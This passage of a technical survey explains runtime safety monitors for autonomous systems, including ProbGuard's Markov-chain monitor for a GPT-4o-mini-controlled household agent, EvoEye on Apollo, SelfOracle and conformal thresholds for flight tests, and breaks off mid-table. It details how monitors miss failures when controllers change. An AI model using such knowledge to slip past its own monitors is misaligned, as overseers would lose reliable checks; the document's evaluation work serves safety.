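A bow-tie diagram has a fixed sequence of events, so it is awkward for a system that can move back and forth between safer and more dangerous situations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain instead. It was designed mainly for agents controlled by large language models, such as household robots that plan their own tasks, but it can monitor any system whose states it can observe.

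Designers first write a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates. For a kitchen robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers defines a symbolic state. Three predicates give eight combinations, and the designers remove any that are impossible.

ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. The method can also add one to the count for every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the data does not get a probability of zero.

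Consider a simpler chain with invented probabilities. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off with probability 0.6, which ends the task safely, and leaves the room with probability 0.4. Once it has left, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let x be the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and y the chance from outside. Then

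x = 0.6 + 0.4y

y = 0.7x

The solution is x = 0.83 and y = 0.58. A higher threshold makes the monitor more cautious. With a threshold of 0.7, it would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, well before the robot broke the ten-minute rule. At 0.9, it would intervene while the robot was still at the stove.

Some rules have deadlines. For example, a car may have to stop within 10 seconds of detecting a yellow light. ProbGuard handles these by adding a countdown to the state, so that a yellow light with 8 seconds left and a yellow light with 1 second left are different states. A violation occurs if the countdown ends before the car stops.

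### ProbGuard and REDriver on simulated roads

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and compared it with a rule-based monitor called REDriver. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) expressed Chinese traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. REDriver checks the car's planned path against these laws and calculates a margin, the distance from a violation. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned speed peaks at 85, the margin is 5 km/h. When a law requires several conditions at once, REDriver uses the smallest of their margins.

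REDriver can also change the plan. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a car is about to pass a stop line as the light turns red. The margin falls from 42 at the start to 6.15 after six seconds, below the threshold of 10. REDriver calculates which quantity would increase the margin most effectively and moves the car's planned position at that moment back by 7.7 metres.

The margin is easy to inspect but hard to compare between laws. A margin of 0.8 could mean 0.8 metres from a stop line or 0.8 metres per second below a speed limit, which carry different risks. Probabilities all share one scale, which is the main argument for ProbGuard, provided that its probabilities are accurate.

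The table shows how many seconds before a violation each monitor gave its first warning. ProbGuard's threshold is the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, and REDriver's is the lowest acceptable margin.

| Violation | ProbGuard, 30% | ProbGuard, 70% | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
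| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

ProbGuard's longest warnings came with too many false alarms to be useful. At a threshold of 70%, it raised an alarm in every safe run that Wang and colleagues tested, and at 50% it did so in 75% of them. Only the 30% threshold produced no false alarms. At that threshold, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning, but less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

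At that threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's least cautious setting in six scenarios. Against REDriver's most cautious setting, it warned earlier in two, at the same time in two and later in three. Wang and colleagues do not give REDriver's false positive rate, so the comparison cannot show which monitor better balances early warnings against false alarms. ProbGuard also had the advantage of a separate chain for each scenario, learned from 30 runs of that scenario.

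The false alarms also reveal a problem with the probabilities. When a calibrated monitor estimates that the chance of staying safe is below 50%, fewer than half of those runs should end safely. On ordinary roads, where most journeys involve no violation, a monitor whose estimate fell below 50% on three quarters of safe journeys would not be calibrated. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain. Another likely cause is that they used scenarios designed to produce violations, which made violations much more common than in normal traffic.

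They also say the probabilities are well calibrated, and give the example of a left turn in which the estimated collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. It makes sense that the risk is higher in that case, but this does not show that the percentages are calibrated.

### Warning or stopping a household agent

The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. Wang and colleagues compared two responses to an alarm. ProbGuard either ended the task or added a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent choose another action. The warning named the safety rule and explained why a violation was likely.

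| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the 90% threshold reduced unsafe outcomes by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer than a fifth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Warnings at the same threshold reduced unsafe outcomes by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original completions, which was better on both measures than stopping at the 50% threshold. The risk estimates came from the same kind of Markov chain, so the improvement came from changing the fallback from stopping to warning. A false alarm does much less harm when it makes the agent reconsider than when it ends the task.

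However, a warning works only if the agent responds to it, and the agent remained unsafe in about one task in seven. ProbGuard had also learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs of that task, so the results do not show how well it would work on new tasks.

### What the sampling guarantee covers

Thirty runs may give a poor estimate of a rare transition. Wang and colleagues therefore use a mathematical result that shows how many runs are enough. If p is the true chance of staying safe and p̂ is the estimate, the guarantee has the form

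Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 10 percentage points of the truth. For driving, this guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. For the household tasks, Wang and colleagues used a stronger guarantee that covers many safety properties at once and requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Their experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the results above. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data.

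The stronger version is impractical for driving because a car's symbolic state rarely changes from one tenth of a second to the next. Suppose the car leaves its current state in 2 of every 100,000 steps, once towards safety and once towards a violation. Its chance of staying safe is 50%. If the true probability of moving towards a violation were 2 in 100,000 instead of 1, a difference of only a thousandth of a percentage point, the chance of staying safe would be 33%.

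Even with enough runs, an estimate that can be off by 10 percentage points is acceptable only for large risks. It could help a household robot decide whether a 40% chance of an accident is too high. It could not distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, a distinction that matters much more for a car in ordinary traffic.

The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic states contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the only predicate about speed is whether the car is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, a car at walking pace and one at motorway speed would share a state, and the chain would give both the same chance of stopping before a red light. More runs would make this average more precise, but it would still be wrong for both cars. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

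The guarantee also does not cover changes in the world, because it only compares the learned chain with the process that produced the recorded runs. That process was a simulator in both of ProbGuard's applications. If real pedestrians step into the road more often than simulated ones, the true probabilities will differ from the learned ones, and more simulated runs will not correct the error. ProbGuard does not update its chain during operation, so it would keep using the old values.

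### Intervals for uncertain probabilities

When data are limited, a model can store a range for each probability instead of a single number. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with interval hidden Markov models. "Hidden" means that the monitor cannot see the true state and must infer it from imperfect observations. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft approaches a runway while vehicles move on the ground, and the monitor receives only noisy measurements of the vehicles' positions.

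Each transition starts with a very wide interval, such as 1% to 99%, which narrows as data arrive. If a transition occurs k times in N visits to a state, and the old interval carries the weight of n earlier visits, each end of the interval changes as follows:

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

With n = 10, seeing the transition twice in 10 visits gives an interval of about 11% to 60%, while seeing it 200 times in 1,000 visits gives 19.8% to 20.8%. If new data contradict the old interval, the method gives the old interval less weight.

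The monitor estimates risk as the highest value under any model that fits within the intervals. It is therefore most cautious in situations that rarely appear in the data. During training, the method also finds observations where the highest and lowest risks are far apart and runs more simulations from similar situations.

Skurka and colleagues prove that this never underestimates risk compared with an ideal monitor that knows the true model, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. With limited data, the updates do not guarantee that they do. In the example with 1,000 visits, chance alone would typically shift the observed frequency by more than a percentage point, so the true probability could easily be just outside the interval. The intervals converge on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but only if the model has the right states.

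In experiments, the method was usually cautious anyway. In a simulation of one robot observing another, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Most of the ordinary model's errors were small. Skurka and colleagues then built an artificial example with situations that rarely appeared in training, in which the ordinary model sometimes classed a high risk as low.

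They also compared the interval models with two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from observations. One used regression, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction, which sets limits on prediction errors using separate data. On most of the smaller tests, the interval models missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every threshold and had false positive rates close to the ideal. The regression monitor was less accurate, and the conformal monitor performed much worse. Skurka and colleagues think this is because it was designed for systems without random behaviour.

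The tests favoured the interval models because the simulated systems were themselves Markov models, and the learning method knew their possible states and transitions in advance. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the variables in a model of the game snakes and ladders, the interval monitor missed more dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at some thresholds, but it still did better than the alternatives.

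Large models were another difficulty. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method produced estimates far from the ideal, possibly because violations were rarer and training stopped too early. A version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Even this larger model described only one aircraft's approach, using distances and positions that people had divided into steps. A list of states for everything a car's cameras might see would be far longer, and nobody could be sure it was complete.

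## A monitor trained on simulated crashes: EvoEye on the Apollo driving system

Unlike ProbGuard and the interval models, EvoEye does not need people to write a list of states in advance. Cheng and colleagues connected it to Apollo, which they ran in the CARLA simulator, and trained a neural network to predict from Apollo's internal signals whether the car would collide within the next three seconds. EvoEye's score is an estimate for a single moment rather than a crash rate.

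### From Apollo's signals to a risk score

Apollo divides the work of driving among modules that send each other messages. In every frame, EvoEye reads the output of four of them.

| Module | Signals that EvoEye reads |
|---|---|
| Perception | Position, heading and speed of each detected obstacle |
| Prediction | Expected path of each obstacle |
| Planning | Path that Apollo intends to follow |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

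Each module has a small neural network that converts its signals into a fixed-length list of numbers. The number of obstacles varies, so the networks for perception and prediction process each obstacle separately and then take a weighted average of the results. The weights are set during training, so a car about to cut in can have more influence than one far behind.

Another network merges the four lists into a description of the frame. The last stage combines the descriptions of the latest ten frames into a score s between 0 and 1. Each run that ended in a collision supplied 59 frames from its last three seconds. That implies about 20 frames per second, so ten frames cover about half a second.

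The network has only about 35,000 parameters. It runs in 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Apollo's control cycle lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds.

To train it, Cheng and colleagues used their three-second labels, with y = 1 for an unsafe frame and y = 0 for a safe one. They chose three seconds on the basis of research into seat belts that tighten before a crash. Training minimises the average binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

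loss = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

For an unsafe frame, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The loss also ties the scores to the base rate in the training data. If the network cannot tell 100 frames apart and 3 of them are unsafe, the average loss is lowest when it gives them all a score of 0.03. That score will be too high on real roads if danger is much rarer there.

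### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

The first training data came from randomly chosen scenarios of two types. In the highway cut-in, six other vehicles overtake, change lanes and brake suddenly. At the unprotected intersection, five vehicles cross or turn in front of the car. Each scenario is a list of settings, such as the other vehicles' speeds and the moment when one of them cuts in. The cut-in has 20 settings and the intersection has 10.

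More random runs might mostly repeat what the monitor already gets right, so EvoEye searches for scenarios that expose its mistakes:

1. It picks an earlier run at random and calculates the monitor's average error in that run and in runs with similar settings. The error in one frame is |s − y|.
2. It either changes the settings slightly, by up to 20% of each setting's range, or picks entirely new ones. A small change is more likely where errors are large or uneven and where few runs have covered the area.
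3. It simulates the new scenario and adds the labelled frames to the training data.
4. After ten new runs, it retrains the monitor on all the data and recalculates the errors.

The probability of a small change is

p = 0.15 + 0.70 × ½(μ + 2σ)(1 − D)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors among neighbouring runs, and D rises from 0 towards 1 as the number of neighbours grows. With μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the probability is 22%, so the search would usually pick new settings at random in such an area.

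Averaging the error over a run also weakens the signal from a missed crash. A cut-in run in the training data had about 590 frames. If the monitor returned 0 throughout such a run and missed the crash, the average error would be only 0.1, the same as for a harmless run in which it returned 0.1 throughout.

Cheng and colleagues ran five rounds of this search, which added 50 runs. They then fixed the network's parameters, so EvoEye does not keep learning while the car drives.

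### SelfOracle and its reconstruction error

Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with time to collision, RSS and SelfOracle, a learned monitor that needs no examples of crashes. They calculated time to collision and RSS from the positions and speeds that Apollo perceived, not from the simulator's exact values, so perception errors affected both as they would in a real car.

SelfOracle raises an alarm when the camera image looks unfamiliar. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. They trained it only on normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the two images:

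e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one of the N colour values in the camera image and x′ᵢ is its rebuilt value. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.01 if every value is wrong by 0.1, and 0.09 if every value is wrong by 0.3.

SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. It sets the threshold at the level that a chosen share of normal frames, such as 5%, would exceed. During driving, it averages the error over several frames so that one odd image does not cause an alarm.

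Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, most of which added darkness, rain, snow or fog. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance.

However, an unfamiliar image does not always mean danger, and a car can cut in sharply on a road that looks normal. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it does not use information about the driving network's internal workings. The comparison with EvoEye also tested SelfOracle outside its original purpose, because the scenarios varied other vehicles' movements instead of the weather and light.

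### Results at the cut-in and the intersection

Cheng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on runs without a collision. The table shows the results on separate test runs. The learned monitors' figures are averages over three rounds of training.

| Monitor | Cut-in: recall | Cut-in: precision | Cut-in: AUROC | Intersection: recall | Intersection: precision | Intersection: AUROC |
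|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 0.711 | 21.6% | 32.5% | 0.663 |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 0.688 | 26.9% | 37.0% | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 0.782 | 52.5% | 49.6% | 0.903 |
| EvoEye before the search | 47.0% | 20.4% | 0.872 | 76.3% | 56.3% | 0.965 |
| EvoEye after the search | 53.9% | 23.5% | 0.900 | 77.6% | 55.8% | 0.967 |

Even before the search, EvoEye flagged far more unsafe frames than the best alternative, which was RSS at the cut-in and SelfOracle at the intersection. The cut-in result is less certain because the test contained only 25 crashes and recall varied between the three rounds of training, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points.

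With a stricter target of 1% false positives, EvoEye's recall before the search fell to 17.6% at the cut-in and 54.3% at the intersection, still higher than the other monitors' recall. The time-to-collision monitor flagged none of the unsafe frames at the cut-in. Cheng and colleagues suggest that safe and unsafe scenes may involve similar speeds and distances until a car starts to change lanes.

Much of the information useful to the monitor came from Apollo's own response to traffic. In the cut-in scenario, a version that used only planning and control signals had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.831 for one that used only perception and prediction signals. In the intersection scenario, the perception and prediction version did better, at 0.959 compared with 0.936. Using all four types of signal gave the highest AUROC in both scenarios.

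The benefit of the search is less clear than that of the network. When Cheng and colleagues gave the monitor the same number of extra runs chosen at random, its recall at the cut-in rose from 47.0% to 51.2%, while the search raised it to 53.9%. This 2.7-point difference is small compared with the variation between training rounds. At the intersection, random runs lowered recall to 74.5%, while the search raised it to 77.6%.

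The search helped more with crashes that the first monitor had missed. At the cut-in, recall on these runs rose from 25.3% to 39.8% with the search, compared with 28.5% with random runs and 31.1% with AVFuzzer, which looks for crashes rather than the monitor's mistakes. Any retrained monitor would probably improve somewhat on runs chosen because the first one failed, but this advantage applied to all three methods.

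### One warning or ten in a row

SelfOracle did better on one measure, the share of crashes in which it flagged at least one frame beforehand. For cut-in crashes, that share was 97.3%, compared with 81.3% for EvoEye before the search.

This is an easy test to pass, because each crash gives a monitor 59 chances. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 59 with a probability of

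1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

It would also raise a false alarm in almost every safe run. The calculation does not describe SelfOracle exactly, because SelfOracle's alarms are not random and its averaging makes them cluster. But the calculation shows that, by this measure, a monitor could detect almost every crash without recognising danger.

EvoEye moved ahead of SelfOracle when Cheng and colleagues required ten flagged frames in a row, or about half a second of continuous warning. EvoEye then detected 34.7% of the cut-in crashes, compared with 12.0% for SelfOracle, and 72.1% of the crashes at the intersection, compared with 44.2%. Steadier warnings are more useful for triggering a fallback such as emergency braking, which should not switch on and off from one frame to the next.

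EvoEye also warned earlier than SelfOracle. When a warning required three flagged frames in a row, EvoEye's warnings at the cut-in came an average of 2.31 seconds before the collision, compared with 1.10 seconds for SelfOracle. These averages cover only the crashes that each monitor detected. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows by about 18 m/s in 2.31 seconds, but only about 9 m/s in 1.10 seconds.

### Why precision would collapse on ordinary roads

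EvoEye's precision of 20.4% at the cut-in follows from its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate. Of the 55,147 test frames, 1,475 were unsafe, or 2.7%. A recall of 47% gives 693 correct alarms, and a false positive rate of 5% on the other 53,672 frames gives 2,684 false alarms. The precision is therefore 693 out of 3,377, or 20.5%, close to the published figure.

The base rate also explains most of the difference in precision between the two scenarios. At the intersection, 52% of the test runs ended in a collision, so 8.7% of the frames were unsafe. If only 2.7% had been unsafe, as in the cut-in scenario, the same monitor's precision would have been below 30% instead of 56.3%.

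Now suppose that one frame in a million is unsafe, while recall stays at 47% and the false positive rate at 5%:

precision = 0.47 × 0.000001 / (0.47 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0000094

Only about one alarm in 106,000 would be correct. The alarm would also be on for three minutes of every hour of safe driving. The monitor's false positive rate would have to fall to about one in two million for half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall.

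Even one unsafe frame in a million is a high base rate for ordinary traffic. At 20 frames per second and 59 unsafe frames per collision, that rate implies a collision every 820 hours, or every 25,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. This is about 20 times the American rate of two collisions per million miles.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A change in the base rate also makes the scores wrong as probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, deal with this problem for any classifier whose training data contain the classes in unrealistic proportions. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If π is the base rate in training and π′ is the real one, the corrected score s′ satisfies

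s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of danger given certain signals equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common those signals are in unsafe frames than in safe ones. Dividing those odds by the old base-rate odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the new base-rate odds gives the corrected odds.

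In the cut-in training data, 3.1% of frames were unsafe. If the scores were calibrated on that data, a score of 0.7 would mean the signals were about 73 times as common in unsafe frames as in safe ones. With a base rate of one unsafe frame in a million, the corrected probability of a collision within three seconds would be about one in 14,000.

The correction multiplies all odds by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking or AUROC. It also cannot fix a badly calibrated score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size, so odds that were double the true odds before the correction are still double afterwards. The measures Cheng and colleagues used, such as recall, precision and AUROC, do not test calibration.

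The correction works only if safe and unsafe frames each produce the same mix of signals as they did in training, so that only the base rate changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that, under the same assumption, the old recall and false positive rate are good estimates for the new data.

This assumption would probably not hold on real roads. The safe frames in the cut-in test came from a road with six other vehicles manoeuvring nearby, while much ordinary driving is easier. EvoEye's false positive rate could therefore be well below 5% on an empty road, or above 5% if real sensors produce errors that the simulator lacks.

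A monitor's false positive rate can change substantially even within one simulator. In SelfOracle's original tests, with one of the driving networks and a 5% target, its false positive rate was 4.2% in familiar conditions but 13.4% in unfamiliar weather and light. The figure of one correct alarm in 106,000 therefore illustrates the effect of the base rate and does not predict how EvoEye would perform on the road.

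### Two scenario types, one driving system, one simulator

The training and test runs came from the same two scenario types. The results show that EvoEye can handle new speeds and timings in familiar situations, but they don't establish whether it would detect a different danger, such as a pedestrian or a burst tyre.

All the runs also used Apollo and CARLA. Cheng and colleagues made the test more realistic than many earlier studies, which gave the driving system exact positions, by running Apollo's full perception software on simulated sensor data. But they acknowledge that differences between simulated and real signals could reduce accuracy, and that EvoEye still needs to be validated on real driving data. Later experiments tried to reproduce simulated failures with physical vehicles but did not test EvoEye.

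EvoEye also relies on separate outputs from Apollo's perception, prediction and planning modules. End-to-end driving software may not produce these outputs. Cheng and colleagues say developers could adapt the monitor by changing the networks that process the signals, but they have not tested this.

### When the controller changes

EvoEye monitored one version of Apollo, but developers update driving software often, and a new version may crash in different ways. A monitor that worked well with the old version may then miss more of the new version's crashes.

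In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car in CARLA. They saved five versions of a neural network at different stages of its training and paired each with the same rule-based monitor. The monitor measured distances and relative speeds with lidar, a laser sensor, and braked when an obstacle was too close.

They first ran each controller without the monitor, over 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Its coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented, so

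crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The next table compares crash rates for two versions of the controller. The rates are for the whole vehicle and are not estimates of risk at a given moment.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
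| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 alone crashed 26% less often than version 2 alone, but when both had the monitor, version 5 crashed 18% more often. Version 5 already avoided many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the rest.

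Averaged over four levels of traffic, version 5 crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Developers who had measured coverage with version 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have expected a rate of 0.107.

Terrosi and colleagues say this shows that the effect can happen, but not that it is common. Their cars crashed every few kilometres, and the five versions came from a single course of training. The replay also ignored false alarms before the last two seconds, so the monitor could not cause accidents. In real traffic, sudden braking after a false alarm might cause a rear-end collision.

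*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a simulated robot arm that placed a cube in a tray. The study used a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The model assessed the result rather than predicting danger, but it could miss failures in the same way as a monitor.

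Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. One kind of failure was a hover, in which the arm held the cube above the tray floor without releasing it. The judge misclassified 31.1% of hovers as successes without training and 50.0% with it. With training, a larger share of the hovers were below the tray's rim, where the gap under the cube was hidden from the camera. In a separate test, the judge classified 148 of 160 hovers below the rim as successes, and none of 160 above it.

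In both studies, the share of failures that the monitor or judge missed rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the heavier traffic, the controller's crashes fell by only 26%, so undetected crashes rose. In the other study, hovers fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%, so undetected hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. A less effective monitor therefore makes the whole system worse only if the controller doesn't improve enough to offset the larger share of missed failures.

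Guan and colleagues trained the arm on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so it did not learn to fool the judge. But part of the effect came from how they updated its simple scripted controller. When they refitted the controller to all attempts, including failures, the judge still accepted 41.4% of hovers. A neural network might not show the same pattern.

Some monitors seem to work fairly well with a new controller. *ReAP* (2026) describes a learned monitor that uses camera images and a robot's proposed actions. In simulated tasks, the monitor performed worse on a new controller than on the one it was trained on, but the results were relatively close.

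An update can also cause more false alarms. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that a driving system may handle new conditions well while a monitor like SelfOracle still flags them as unfamiliar. They retrained the monitor using images from moments when it raised an alarm but the simulated car was driving well. This greatly reduced false alarms without reducing the monitor's ability to predict failures.

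Rule-based monitors can become outdated too, although they are easier to correct. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety shield, a filter that replaces a controller's unsafe commands with safe ones. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force.

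As with RSS, this distance is too short if the vehicle can no longer brake as hard as the formula assumes, for example because of worn brakes. The method of Stolz and colleagues automatically passes known changes in the vehicle to the shield. Engineers cannot correct EvoEye by changing one number, because its information about how Apollo crashes is spread across the network's parameters.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) suggests measuring the safety gained, the availability lost and the hazard that remains. Testing EvoEye this way would require new simulated runs with the updated version of Apollo, because the old recordings only show how the previous version crashed.

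## Calibrating a monitor on simulated flights: a flight-test warning system

Cheng and colleagues chose EvoEye's threshold to limit false alarms and then measured how many dangerous moments it missed. Developers who worry more about misses can instead choose an acceptable miss rate and calculate the threshold from it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting errors, can set this threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even with only a few dozen unsafe examples.

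*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to test flights. Engineers only partly know how a test aircraft behaves, so test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to let them measure it. The aircraft may unexpectedly exceed a safety limit, and the pilot needs a warning early enough to abort. The researchers, from Stanford University and the US Air Force, trained and tested their monitor entirely in simulation.

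### Simulating an uncertain aircraft

The simulated aircraft follows a linear model:

ẋ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

The state x consists of the roll rate, the yaw rate and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel. The control input u gives the positions of the ailerons and the rudder. The output y contains all five of these quantities and the lateral acceleration. The matrices A, B, C and D describe how the aircraft responds. Since their true values are uncertain, each simulated run uses new values drawn at random from a known range, which could come from earlier flights.

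In each run, the pilot performs a rudder doublet, applying rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The run becomes unsafe if the lateral acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity, in either direction. The monitor has to raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds before that happens. If an alarm came exactly 0.25 seconds ahead and the pilot took half a second to react, the aircraft would reach the limit before the pilot responded. Feldman, Harp and colleagues suggest adding a model of the pilot's reactions in future work.

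### A linear forecast and a nearest-neighbour score

At each moment, the monitor takes the latest three outputs, recorded 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts the output 0.25 seconds ahead:

ŷ = Mo + μ

Here o is the list of 18 recorded numbers, and M and μ are values the researchers fitted to the safe runs by least squares. Three outputs are more useful than one because they show how quickly the aircraft is responding. For example, if the last three lateral accelerations were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 g, a straight line through them would reach 0.55 g 0.25 seconds later, even though the current value is well below the limit.

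The monitor then compares the forecast with stored examples. From each unsafe run, it stores the forecast for the moment when the aircraft reached the limit, made 0.25 seconds earlier. It also stores forecasts from 50 moments in each safe run. The score of a new forecast is

s = d_u² − d_s²

where d_u is the distance to the nearest unsafe example and d_s the distance to the nearest safe one. A forecast 0.2 from an unsafe example and 0.5 from a safe one scores 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. If the distances were the other way round, the score would be +0.21. Low scores therefore indicate danger, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or below a threshold.

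### Deriving the conformal threshold

To set the threshold, the monitor scores each of its N unsafe examples, leaving that example out so that it cannot be its own nearest neighbour. It then sorts the N scores from lowest to highest.

Suppose that a new flight is also going to become unsafe. The guarantee assumes that this flight and the simulated unsafe runs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new flight's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it is one of the k lowest with probability k/(N + 1).

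If the threshold is the k-th lowest of the stored scores, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the new score has one of those k ranks. To keep the miss rate at or below ε, k/(N + 1) must be at least 1 − ε. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Feldman, Harp and colleagues used 50 unsafe runs, which gives the following ranks.

| Target miss rate ε | 51 × (1 − ε) | Rank k | Chance of a miss, 1 − k/51 |
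|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.80 | 41 | 19.6% |
| 10% | 45.90 | 46 | 9.8% |
| 5% | 48.45 | 49 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 49.98 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 50.49 | 51 | None: there are only 50 scores |

With 50 runs, the monitor can guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% only by sounding the alarm constantly. Setting a useful threshold requires at least 99 unsafe runs for a 1% guarantee and at least 999 for a 0.1% guarantee.

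With a nearest-neighbour score, this argument strictly requires counting the new flight as a possible neighbour of the stored examples, which could lower their scores. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, prove that leaving the new flight out can only raise the threshold, so it may cause extra alarms but not extra misses.

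Because of this result, developers can use the same unsafe runs as both stored examples and calibration data. With other learned monitors, they usually have to set some runs aside for calibration. Setting aside 10 of 25 unsafe runs, for example, would raise the lowest miss rate they could guarantee from 1 in 26 to 1 in 11. However, developers must not fit the forecast to the unsafe runs, because it might then predict them better than it predicts a new flight, and the scores would no longer be comparable.

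The monitor checks the aircraft many times during a manoeuvre, but the guarantee depends on only one of those checks, 0.25 seconds before the limit. Earlier alarms can only reduce misses. But on a safe flight, every extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

### Results on 500 test trajectories

Feldman, Harp and colleagues trained the monitor on ten separate data sets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 simulated trajectories. They compared their score with four alternatives, all with conformal thresholds.

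| Score | Information used |
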